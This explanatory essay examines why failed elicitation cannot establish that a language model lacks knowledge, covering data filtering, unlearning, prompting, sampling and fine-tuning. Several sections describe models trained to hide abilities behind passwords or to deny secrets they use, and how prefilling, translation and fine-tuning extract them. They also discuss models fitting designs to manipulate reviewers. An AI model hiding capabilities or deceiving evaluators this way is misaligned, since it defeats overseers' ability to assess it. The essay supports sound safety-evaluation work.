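# Why failed elicitation cannot establish that a model lacks knowledge

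## Claims that a model lacks knowledge, and why they are hard to prove

A restriction claim is a claim that an AI model lacks knowledge of a particular subject, such as how to make pathogens, how people think, or its own status as an AI system. Some proposals for safer AI work only if such a claim is true. Developers have also made restriction claims about existing models, mostly concerning weapons, and they usually cite tests in which the knowledge did not appear. Those tests prove less than people tend to assume, partly because failing to find something does not by itself prove that it is absent, and partly because of how AI models store knowledge.

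### How a model holds knowledge, and how people look for it

Most of the models in question are language models, which take in text and predict what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their predictions depend on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A model that can name the capital of France does so because its weights together make "Paris" a likely next token. Nobody types facts into the weights, and they contain no entry for France that an inspector could look up or delete, so we can't check whether a model knows a fact by searching for its entry, as we could with a database.

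People mostly find out what a model knows by using it. They give it some text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Sampling means drawing the reply from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, round of training that changes the model's weights using chosen examples. It can bring out something the model had already learned or teach it something new.

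Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can make a large difference to their answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that a model whose weights anyone can download scored 50.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest, with the same weights both times.

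Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show what it knows or can do, by prompting, sampling, fine-tuning or adding tools. It fails when the knowledge sought does not appear. Researchers can also look for knowledge in the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to reply. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from those numbers.

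### Who wants a model that does not know something

Kumar and Garrabrant gave an early argument for wanting a model that lacks certain knowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which asked safety researchers to put more effort into AI that works without models of human preferences and behaviour. Their main example is a system that designs a city's transit network, which human reviewers then approve. If the system has no model of people, the most likely explanation for the approval is that the design is good. If it does have one, it may instead have fitted the design to what reviewers like. The review is then a less independent check, and it will miss a bad design that looks good where such a design is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant add that manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them, so a bug in a system that has such a model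 could do more damage.

One difficulty they acknowledged is that the tasks people set carry information about people. A transit network serves human passengers, so it is hard to state a transit problem without describing them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever made it. A developer could therefore remove every psychology textbook from the training data and still not know whether the model had learned anything about human minds.

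STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, relies entirely on restricting what a model knows to make it safe. Developers would train the model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that its reasoning involved nothing else. The hope is that a model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much less able to trick anyone. However, such a model could not help align other AI systems with people, and the plan works only if developers can tell whether the restriction holds.

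Suppose a laboratory trains a "materials model" on crystal structures, chemistry and engineering data, and announces that the model has no knowledge of human psychology or of being a trained AI. A regulator asks how the laboratory knows this.

The restriction claims that developers make about real models are narrower, and they rest mainly on two methods, filtering and unlearning. Filtering removes documents on a subject before training. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, turned to filtering partly because testers can often still get "unlearned" knowledge out of a model.

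The resulting claims differ a good deal in strength. Chen and colleagues, working at Anthropic, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. They claim a reduction in harmful knowledge, and the results support no stronger claim. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper that tested filtering on medical knowledge, also makes a claim of degree. It reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", which means roughly that the filtered model was as weak on medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

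In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) go further. They trained models from scratch without documents on dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses, and write that these models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge". Their evidence is stronger than a low test score alone, because the models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. The word "internalized" matters, though, because the same models could use the information when a prompt supplied it.

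OpenAI also used a failed attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities as evidence that its downloadable model lacked them. The company filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The copy did not reach what OpenAI classes as "High" capability. OpenAI took this as evidence about what hostile users could achieve with the same weights, which is sound to the extent that its own attempt was at least as good as theirs would be.

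Claims that a model lacks knowledge can affect whether its weights are released. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. The study behind that post, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, but fine-tuning on sequences from the removed families restored their performance, as measured by loss, for about 80 dollars of computer time. The models may have learned the missing material from the fine-tuning data, so this does not show that they already knew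 it. It does show that a model that lacks knowledge at release can acquire it later for little money.

Interest has also spread from weapons to what a model knows about its own situation. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien describes early work on how much discussion of AI safety, including the methods people use to test and control models, appears in popular training datasets. He hopes to train models without that material and see how their behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage. In either project, someone would eventually have to say what the resulting model does not know, as the materials model's developer already has to.

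### One success against every possible failure

Let *T* be the set of all tests that anyone could run on a model: every prompt, every number of samples, every fine-tuning run, every added tool, every probe. Count the model as knowing a subject *X* if at least one of these tests would reveal that knowledge. The two opposite claims then have different logical forms:

- The model knows *X*: ∃ *t* ∈ *T* such that *t* reveals *X*. (Some test reveals it.)
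- The model does not know *X*: ∀ *t* ∈ *T*, *t* does not reveal *X*. (No test reveals it.)

One successful test proves that a model has the knowledge. The claim that it lacks the knowledge covers every test in *T*, so a thousand failed tests verify the claim for those thousand and leave it unproven for the rest.

The restriction claim is hard to prove because *T* is enormous and has no fixed membership. A universal statement about a small, fixed set can be easy to prove. For example, anyone can verify that all ten coins in a box are copper by looking at each one.

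The size is easy to illustrate with prompts alone. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and consider only prompts of exactly ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence. There are

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

of them. A machine that tried a billion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. And 50,000 is a small vocabulary by recent standards. OpenAI's downloadable models use 201,088 tokens, which raises the count to about 10⁵³, and they accept prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, for which the number of possibilities has around 695,000 digits.

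These figures overstate the practical problem somewhat. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, and a model that can answer a question in one wording can usually answer it in many others, so a tester need not try them all. But *T* includes more than prompts. Each prompt could be combined with a different number of samples, a different fine-tuning run or a different set of tools. *T* also includes techniques that nobody has invented yet, which a tester cannot sample.

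Evaluators often put the same point in terms of bounds. A lower bound is a level of ability the model certainly reaches, and an upper bound is a level it certainly does not exceed. A claim that a model lacks knowledge sets an upper bound at or near zero. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish only lower bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers tested on exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the first published test it exploited 5% of them. Another team then built better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

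The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it can show under better elicitation. Nobody could have known from the first result how large this gap was. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits how the testers tried to elicit the capability is really a claim about one testing configuration. The model did score 5%, but that result never established what share of these flaws it can exploit.

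A low average on an ordinary benchmark is also weak evidence for a restriction claim, because the claim is about the most a model can do. Benchmarks run a model over hundreds of tasks, too many for people to step in each time it refuses a request or a piece of software breaks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that finding a model's maximum instead takes a few expensive attempts in which people clear such obstacles.

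Some restriction claims do not require every test in *T*. Barnett and Thiergart note that if the worry is criminals misusing a model, the evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the criminals, because humans cannot misuse a capability that no human can elicit. The claim then has to cover only the tests that an attacker could run. This helps with weapons, at least while the weights stay secure and the evaluators have access that attackers lack. It helps much less with the materials model, where the concern is what the system itself might do with knowledge of people, because it might use knowledge that its evaluators never found. In later theoretical work, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on ability without the model's cooperation.

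### When a success misleads

The asymmetry as stated is slightly oversimplified, because a correct answer does not always show knowledge. The simplest reason is guessing. A program that answers ten four-option questions at random will get at least half of them right about 8% of the time.

Memorised answers are harder to notice. A lookup table containing only the exact questions of one test and their correct answers would get a perfect score, but would have no answer to a question with even one word changed. The score alone cannot distinguish this table from an expert. Something similar could happen with a language model, since its training data may include a public test's questions and answers. Fine-tuning a model as part of a test may also teach it the knowledge that the test then detects, as may have happened with the protein models above.

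A success remains stronger evidence than a failure because its rival explanations are few and known, and a tester can address each of them. More questions make lucky guessing improbable, new or reworded questions can't be answered from a lookup table, and careful choice of fine-tuning data guards against teaching the model the answers. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, prepared a subset of their biology questions to resist multiple-choice shortcuts. A failure is harder to interpret because any test that nobody tried might have revealed the knowledge.

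Positive claims can be hard to prove too. "The model can add" is easy to establish if it means that the model can add some numbers, but very hard if it means that the model never makes a mistake when adding. The second meaning is also a universal claim, and *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that finite testing from outside cannot in general certify universal claims.

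### What a failure is worth

Failed elicitation is some evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Suppose a test would reveal a piece of knowledge half the time if the model had it, and never if it did not. A model that lacks the knowledge will always fail this test, so failure is twice as likely as it is for a model that has it. Seeing a failure should therefore make us more confident that the knowledge is absent. A failure provides no evidence only when the test would have failed whether or not the model had the knowledge.

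People often accept universal negatives on this basis. An engineer can conclude that a building has no gas leak without testing all the air in it, because she knows how sensitive her detector is. People who test language models seldom have a comparable figure for their prompts, and without one they cannot tell whether a hundred failures are strong evidence or almost none. Barnett and Thiergart deny that a failed test is, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is missing, but their wording allows that it may be some evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the most a clean result can count towards safety can be computed from the test's design and budget.

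To judge how much the materials model's failures show, the laboratory must first define "knows nothing of human psychology" precisely enough that a test could contradict it. It must then ask the model directly, give it tasks that need the knowledge without naming it, check whether it can combine facts it learned separately, and try again with long reasoning and tools. Probes can look for knowledge that the model's replies leave out. Only with these results can anyone calculate how strongly the failures count as evidence that the knowledge is absent. The training data provides further evidence that does not depend on the model's answers. If the model is more capable than the people testing it, some of this evidence is weaker, and the regulator has to decide how much of what remains is enough.

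## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The materials model and its test results here are invented. Its developer claims that it knows nothing about human psychology. Two careful testers could check that claim and reach opposite conclusions. One asks the model why people tend to remember the last items on a list, and gets nonsense. The other asks it to choose among four explanations, and over many such questions the model picks the right one far more often than chance. Neither tester has made a mistake, because they meant different things by "knows" and the developer didn't specify which meaning was intended.

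To make the claim testable, the developer has to fix five things:

1. the content, meaning the facts or skills that the model is supposed to lack;
2. what counts as knowing them: stating them, recognising them, using them, or being able to work them out;
3. who tries to elicit them, and with what budget;
4. which aids the model may have, such as a search tool or background text in the prompt;
5. what success rate counts as absence.

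### Why a subject is harder to certify than a fact

"Human psychology" is a subject, and a claim that a model lacks a subject is a conjunction: the model lacks the first fact, and the second, and so on to the end. Suppose the subject consists of 1,000 facts, and the laboratory is 99% sure of the absence of each one. If the facts are independent, the probability that all of them are absent is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

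or about 1 in 23,000. On average the model would know ten of them. To be 95% sure that the whole subject is absent, the laboratory would have to be about 99.995% sure of each fact.

In practice, the facts are correlated. One textbook contains hundreds of them, and a filter removes or keeps them together depending on whether it catches the book. If all the facts were always present or absent together, the probability that all are absent would be 0.99. Depending on the correlation, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, so a laboratory that claims 0.99 has to argue that the correlation is that strong.

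A weaker claim is much easier to support. On the same assumptions, the probability that the model knows no more than 20 of the 1,000 facts is above 99%. Whether that is good enough depends on the danger. If building a weapon takes ten steps and the model lacks one that its user can't get elsewhere, the model can't supply the whole recipe, so the developer needs only one reliable gap in the model's knowledge. But a few facts about people, such as what reviewers like, could be useful on their own.

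The subject also has no clear boundary. The manual for a hardness tester might warn that operators take about a quarter of a second to react to the needle, which treats reaction time, one of the oldest topics in experimental psychology, as a source of measurement error. Colour charts reflect how human eyes work, and a paper that calls its result "surprising" indicates what its readers expected. People wrote the materials literature for other people, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected this kind of leak even from tasks that seem unrelated to humans.

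The laboratory can sort the doubtful items without a general definition of psychology. It wants the claim in order to protect the review of the model's designs, so it can ask whether each item would help the model predict what reviewers approve. Facts about reaction times probably wouldn't help, but facts about what referees find surprising might. The laboratory should sort the items before testing, because otherwise it could see the model get a fact right and then decide that the fact was never psychology.

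The other half of the laboratory's claim, that the model knows nothing about being a trained AI, needs the same treatment. It covers at least two things the model might know, that trained AI systems exist and that it is one of them. A model could know the first without having inferred the second.

### What counts as knowing

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and whether a restriction claim is true can depend on the definition used. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions into criteria for language models. Its worked example is whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model answered yes when asked directly, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. A strict definition requires a known fact to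 be consistent with everything else the model believes, so by that definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by a looser definition, which requires only that the belief lead to mostly correct predictions about relevant matters. It also meets a definition that requires a justification, since it could explain its answer step by step.

A strict definition of knowledge is cautious when crediting a model with knowledge, but it makes a restriction claim easier to support because the model has more requirements to fall short of. Under such a definition, a developer could cite the platypus result and truthfully say that Llama-3 does not know platypuses are mammals, although anyone who asks will get the right answer. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 54% of the philosophers said that current language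 models do not know things at all. A regulator who adopted that view would have to accept every restriction claim.

The developer should therefore use the most permissive definition under which the knowledge could still do harm. That definition should not require consistency or justification, because a model with a muddled and partly false picture of people could still use it to fit a design to their tastes. Much of the research that Fierro and colleagues reviewed already uses a permissive test, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a single sentence. A tester could go further and count a fact as known if the model ranks right answers above wrong ones.

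The form of a question also affects what kind of evidence the answer gives. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first question will pass the second, some only because they know where London, Paris and Rome are. Broad tests often mix such questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single knowledge benchmark may test recall, the ability to distinguish concepts, judgments of plausibility and multi-step reasoning. A low overall score could hide a high score on one of these.

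### Explicit and implicit knowledge

The hardest case is knowledge that a model never states but that someone could work out from the model. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines a model's explicit knowledge as the questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability, such as how many legs an ant has. The model's implicit knowledge is every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text. For instance, a model generally can't report how probable it finds a given sentence, but anyone with access to its probabilities can calculate this.

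The materials model might have implicit knowledge of its reviewers. Suppose it gives a useless answer when a tester asks whether reviewers prefer short reports. The tester then writes several hundred imaginary review records, half with short reports and half with long ones, and measures the probability the model assigns to "approved" as the next word. If that probability is consistently higher after the short reports, the model contains some information about what reviewers like, even though its answer to the direct question was useless.

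Explicit knowledge is always part of implicit knowledge, since asking a question and sampling an answer is itself an algorithm. But implicit knowledge can extend far beyond explicit knowledge. Hongler and Emil give the example of a model that can tell whether a chess move is legal but plays poorly. Perfect play is in its implicit knowledge, because a program could in principle search every possible game and use the model only to check that the moves are legal. Almost nobody would say that this model knows how to play perfect chess, since the perfect play would come almost entirely from the search.

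No laboratory could truthfully claim that a capable model lacks all implicit knowledge of a subject in this sense. The claim has to set a limit on the computation that testers may use to extract the knowledge. It also has to say whether a chain of thought counts as explicit or implicit, since Hongler and Emil would allow either.

### Who asks, with what help, and how often the model may succeed

A developer worried about misuse can choose the elicitor by specifying who might misuse the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, starts from a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. One of its examples is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack. The results have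 to show that the model does not enable this person to do those tasks as well as someone from the next tier of skill. The harm in question thus determines the content, the elicitor and the threshold.

The developer can check that its evaluators are a match for these people by comparing numbers and skills. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with the terrorists who might act alone. The team is probably larger than all of those terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. But the team is not more capable than everyone who might work on a model with public weights. Any such comparison also becomes outdated as elicitation methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests, which helps only while it still controls the weights.

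A model that fails a task on its own can succeed when given help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes a model's "natural capability", which is how well it does a task without help, from its "intrinsic capability", which is how well it does when testers supply the correct answers to earlier steps. For example, a model might fail to predict a reviewer's decision only because it lacks one fact about reviewers, and succeed once the prompt contains that fact. The filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues had a similar gap between unaided and aided performance. If the materials model will be used with web search, a claim about the model without search has little bearing on the product.

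Finally, the claim needs a threshold for the success rate. "Never" is the wrong threshold because a model that samples its answers will occasionally produce almost anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has a negligible chance of solving from tasks that it solves with a probability above a chosen margin, which leaves some tasks in between. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, the paper puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate at about 3/128, or 2.3%.

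Whether a 2.3% success rate counts as absence depends on how the answers will be used. 100 independent attempts at that rate give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Someone trying passwords will know when one works, but someone seeking advice on how to win over a reviewer may be unable to tell the two good answers from the 98 bad ones. For multiple-choice questions, the threshold for absence has to be near the guessing rate, since a model that scored 0% on four-option questions would have to know which answers to avoid.

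### Three strengths of the claim

The laboratory could now write its claim about the materials model in any of three strengths:

1. The model does not answer questions on psychology.
2. No evaluator with a stated budget can get it to answer them.
3. Nothing in its weights would let it predict people better than a model trained without such data.

The first claim describes ordinary use. It would support a promise that engineers who use the product will not receive amateur counselling from it. A model that knows a lot of psychology would satisfy the claim if it refused to discuss the subject or if a filter blocked its answers. The claim does not cover what happens when someone tries to get round the refusal or the filter.

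Arguments about misuse need the second claim. With all five parts fixed, it might read: "Five specialists with the weights, six months and $500,000 of computing cannot get the model to answer more than 10 of these 500 open-ended questions correctly in over 5% of samples, when it has no search tool and neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning data contain psychology." This is less striking than "knows nothing of human psychology", but the specialists could refute it by getting the model to exceed the 5% rate on an eleventh question. The condition on fine-tuning data stops them from teaching the model psychology.

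*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, sets a demanding version of this standard. Its "inability argument" is that a system could not cause unacceptable outcomes even if its developer published it and removed every restriction. The developer has to show that the system fails the test tasks even after fine-tuning for them, and that it will keep failing them as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. This may be the right claim to aim for with dangerous biology, but it is irrelevant to the materials model because a fraudster can learn psychology from a textbook.

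Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments need a claim of something close to the third strength, as does STEM AI. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of an independent check as a rise in the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, which measures how much either reveals about the other. Knowledge that five specialists failed to extract could still raise it. They would also rather a system's objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences, in case a programming error reversed the objective's sign. Such an error could act on anything in the weights, including what testers had not found.

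A distinction from Redwood Research separates the second strength from the third. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets a limit on what the model might do because something in its deployment inputs "unlocks" dangerous behaviour. For example, the materials model might fail every question in the laboratory's test, then receive a long correspondence between engineers and reviewers during deployment. If that correspondence resembles exchanges between authors and referees in its training data, the model may start to use what it learned from them, even though nobody tried to elicit that knowledge. The laboratory can judge the first kind of elicitation by comparing its team's labour and skill with an attacker's, but it has no such comparison for inputs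 it has not seen.

The laboratory might try a claim between the second and the third, that on the inputs the model will receive in deployment, its designs fit reviewers' tastes no better than the designs of a model trained without data on people. This claim would be enough for the independent check, and it leaves open what else the weights contain. But the laboratory would need to know those inputs well.

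This claim and the third both deal with the chess problem by comparing the materials model with another model. If a long computation could extract good predictions of people from almost any model, it would extract them from the comparison model too, so only the difference between the two models' results matters. The drawback is that the laboratory has to train the comparison model on data that is free of psychology. If both models learned from the same referee reports, the comparison would miss whatever those reports taught them.

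Clean training data would not quite settle the third claim either. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers change the system and try again. Kumar and Garrabrant note that this favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. They think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, but it still carries information about the reviewers into the system. The laboratory should therefore make its claim about one particular set of weights, and count each round of review and repair as further training data about people.

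## Asking the model by prompting, sampling and fine-tuning

Once the laboratory has written down its claim about the materials model, it can try to refute that claim. Testers usually begin with the methods that take the fewest resources, since a plain question may be enough. They ask directly, reword or translate the questions, put examples in the prompt, and draw many samples. If these methods fail, they can fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

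### Direct questions, rewording and examples

Asking a model a question directly shows what it will readily state. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it refused, misread the question or replied in a format that the marking program could not read.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to questions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, another such set. The model's weights did not change, so anyone who had taken the lower scores as its limit would have greatly underestimated it.

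Another of their tasks, joining the last letters of four names, is closer to a restriction claim. The model got 0.2% right, which is low enough to count as absence under almost any threshold. With the extra sentence, it got 57.6% right.

Even the phrase that asks for the final answer can change a model's score. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. It scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another. Random guessing would get about half right, so the 12.8% probably reflects the form of the replies more than the model's reasoning. Adding the sentence about thinking step by step raised the two scores to 91.4% and 87.8%.

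No single wording works for every task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. The laboratory's questions about people are probably more like these than like arithmetic, so the laboratory would have to look for other wordings.

Examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the testers want, and how much they help depends on what they contain. Two MultiArith questions with plain answers raised the score from 17.7% to 33.7%, and eight such examples did no better. Eight examples with the reasoning written out raised it to 93.0%. Testers who report only that they gave the model eight examples could therefore have run either a weak test or a strong one.

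A prompt can also supply the knowledge it is meant to test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares two prompts for translating French words. One is an instruction to imitate a professional translator, which is a fair test of what the model knows. The other includes a French-English dictionary, so a correct answer might show only that the model can look things up. Example answers about psychology would be fair to include in a prompt for the materials model as long as they gave no help with the test questions.

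### A word that the model would give up only in translation

To measure how often such methods miss knowledge, researchers need models that they are sure have it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing their content. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Separate tests confirmed that each model could use its secret. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from the replies.

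Prefilling was the most effective method. The tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Its success rate was above 90% on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. A long prompt of examples in which an assistant gave away secrets achieved little, possibly because the models could not accept a prompt long enough for the method to work.

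The secret word was harder to get. One model's word was "gold", and when the researchers prefilled its reply, it usually produced a wrong word, such as "secret". When they asked for the word in 20 other languages without prefilling, it refused. When they did both, it very often gave the translation of "gold". Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had suppressed the English token "gold" but not its equivalents in other languages.

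A tester who tried each method separately would have recorded two failures and concluded that the model did not know the word. Separate failures therefore don't show that combinations of the methods would fail, and even ten methods make 45 possible pairs.

### Asking many times

When a model samples its answers, a correct answer may be possible but rare. If it has probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

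1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If each sample has probability *p* of containing the answer, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 63% chance in 1,000. It is almost certain to appear in 10,000.

The formula applies only if the tester samples. Many tests, including those of Kojima and colleagues, make the model choose the most probable token at every step. The model then gives the same reply each time, so repeating the question never produces a rare answer.

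Repeated sampling can uncover a lot that a single attempt misses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model the software faults in a test called SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. A computer can often check attempts at programming problems, but questions about people may need an expert to read every answer, which makes 250 attempts much more expensive.

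Some rare successes are luck. If a question has 1,000 plausible answers, a model that finds the right one once in 1,000 attempts has done no better than guessing.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, analysed data released by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 attempts at each problem. A version of Meta's Llama 3 solved one GSM8K problem just 13 times. At that success rate, there is about an 88% chance that 100 samples would include no correct answer. The model never solved 87 of 140 programming problems from another set, but by the same rule that gave 3/128 for 128 failures, its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3/10,000.

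Testers can't make up for taking few samples per question by testing more questions and extrapolating. For example, one model might have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each sample, while another always answers half the questions correctly and never answers the rest. With one sample per question, both score about 50%, however many questions there are. With ten samples per question, the first gets at least one correct answer to 99.9% of the questions, while the second still gets only half.

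Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. Pooled results from *n* samples per question determine the average success rate for up to *n* samples but, except in special cases, not for more than *n*, even with an unlimited supply of questions. They used 16 samples per problem to predict the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000, and could only narrow it to a range. The top of the range was 1.5 times the bottom in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the bottom in the worst. If the laboratory takes 16 samples per question, it should not claim to know what 1,000 would show unless it also states the assumptions behind its extrapolation.

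Sampling will also miss knowledge that affects the model's internal activity but almost never reaches its answers.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can remove a refusal, teach the model the expected form of an answer, or make it easier for the model to use knowledge that no known prompt brings out. It requires access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack.

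Greenblatt and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding task, for example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned this "password-locked" model without using the password. They used its score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover. They did this for programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code and a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU.

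On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. However, demonstrations from a field that the researchers had not locked were not very effective, so fine-tuning the materials model on chemistry questions would probably be a weak test of whether it knows psychology.

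Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that correct solutions to reward were rare. It could not recover the ability when the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens.

Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more common only after ordinary sampling has produced some. In one of their methods, each round of training began with 640 attempts, one per problem. If every attempt had a 0.001 chance of being correct, the sampling formula implies that more than half of such rounds would contain no correct answer.

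*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested models whose abilities were hidden either by a password lock or by a new method designed to be harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from models hidden with the new method, so a tester who relied on prompts would have judged that method easy to defeat on one task and impossible on the other. The paper also found that combining techniques worked better, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

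### Why fine-tuning can miss knowledge

Fine-tuning can fail simply because the demonstrations are poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on demonstrations from a mediocre model, it outperformed the mediocre model but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, which had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to look for dangerous abilities.

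Good demonstrations can also fail if they do not suit the model. In the code criticism task, training on high-quality reference answers never brought the locked model up to its score with the password. Answers in the style the model had originally learned brought it very close to its score with the password on every task. The researchers had those answers because they had made the model. The materials laboratory would not know what its model's best answers look like, since the test is meant to find them.

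Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning may also fail to bring out a model's best strategy for a task. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Fine-tuning that makes such an agent work like a person may make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning could in principle find the better strategy, but there may be too many strategies to search.

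Testers may also have too few demonstrations, because experts have to write them. A laboratory may be able to afford only twenty when the training needs several hundred. Some abilities may be hard to train for at all. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns from what it reads over a month of work. That ability might have developed from learning over shorter periods, without training on month-long tasks, and the developers might not know how to train for it directly.

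The settings of the fine-tuning run matter too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a model that other researchers had treated to resist fine-tuning. After trying many learning rates and lengths of training, they raised its accuracy to that of the untreated model after fine-tuning. A tester who tried only one learning rate might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

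All these methods also assume that people can demonstrate good answers or recognise them, which becomes less certain as models overtake their testers.

### Revealing knowledge or teaching it

Fine-tuning may teach a model the knowledge it is meant to test for. A model that answers questions about psychology after training on psychology may have learned the subject from that training, as the protein models described earlier may have done.

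The objection that demonstrations teach the model something new is weak when there are very few demonstrations. One worked program can't teach a model to program, so when a single example restores most of a model's coding ability, the model must already have had that ability. The objection is more serious for facts, because a few hundred examples can contain a few hundred facts.

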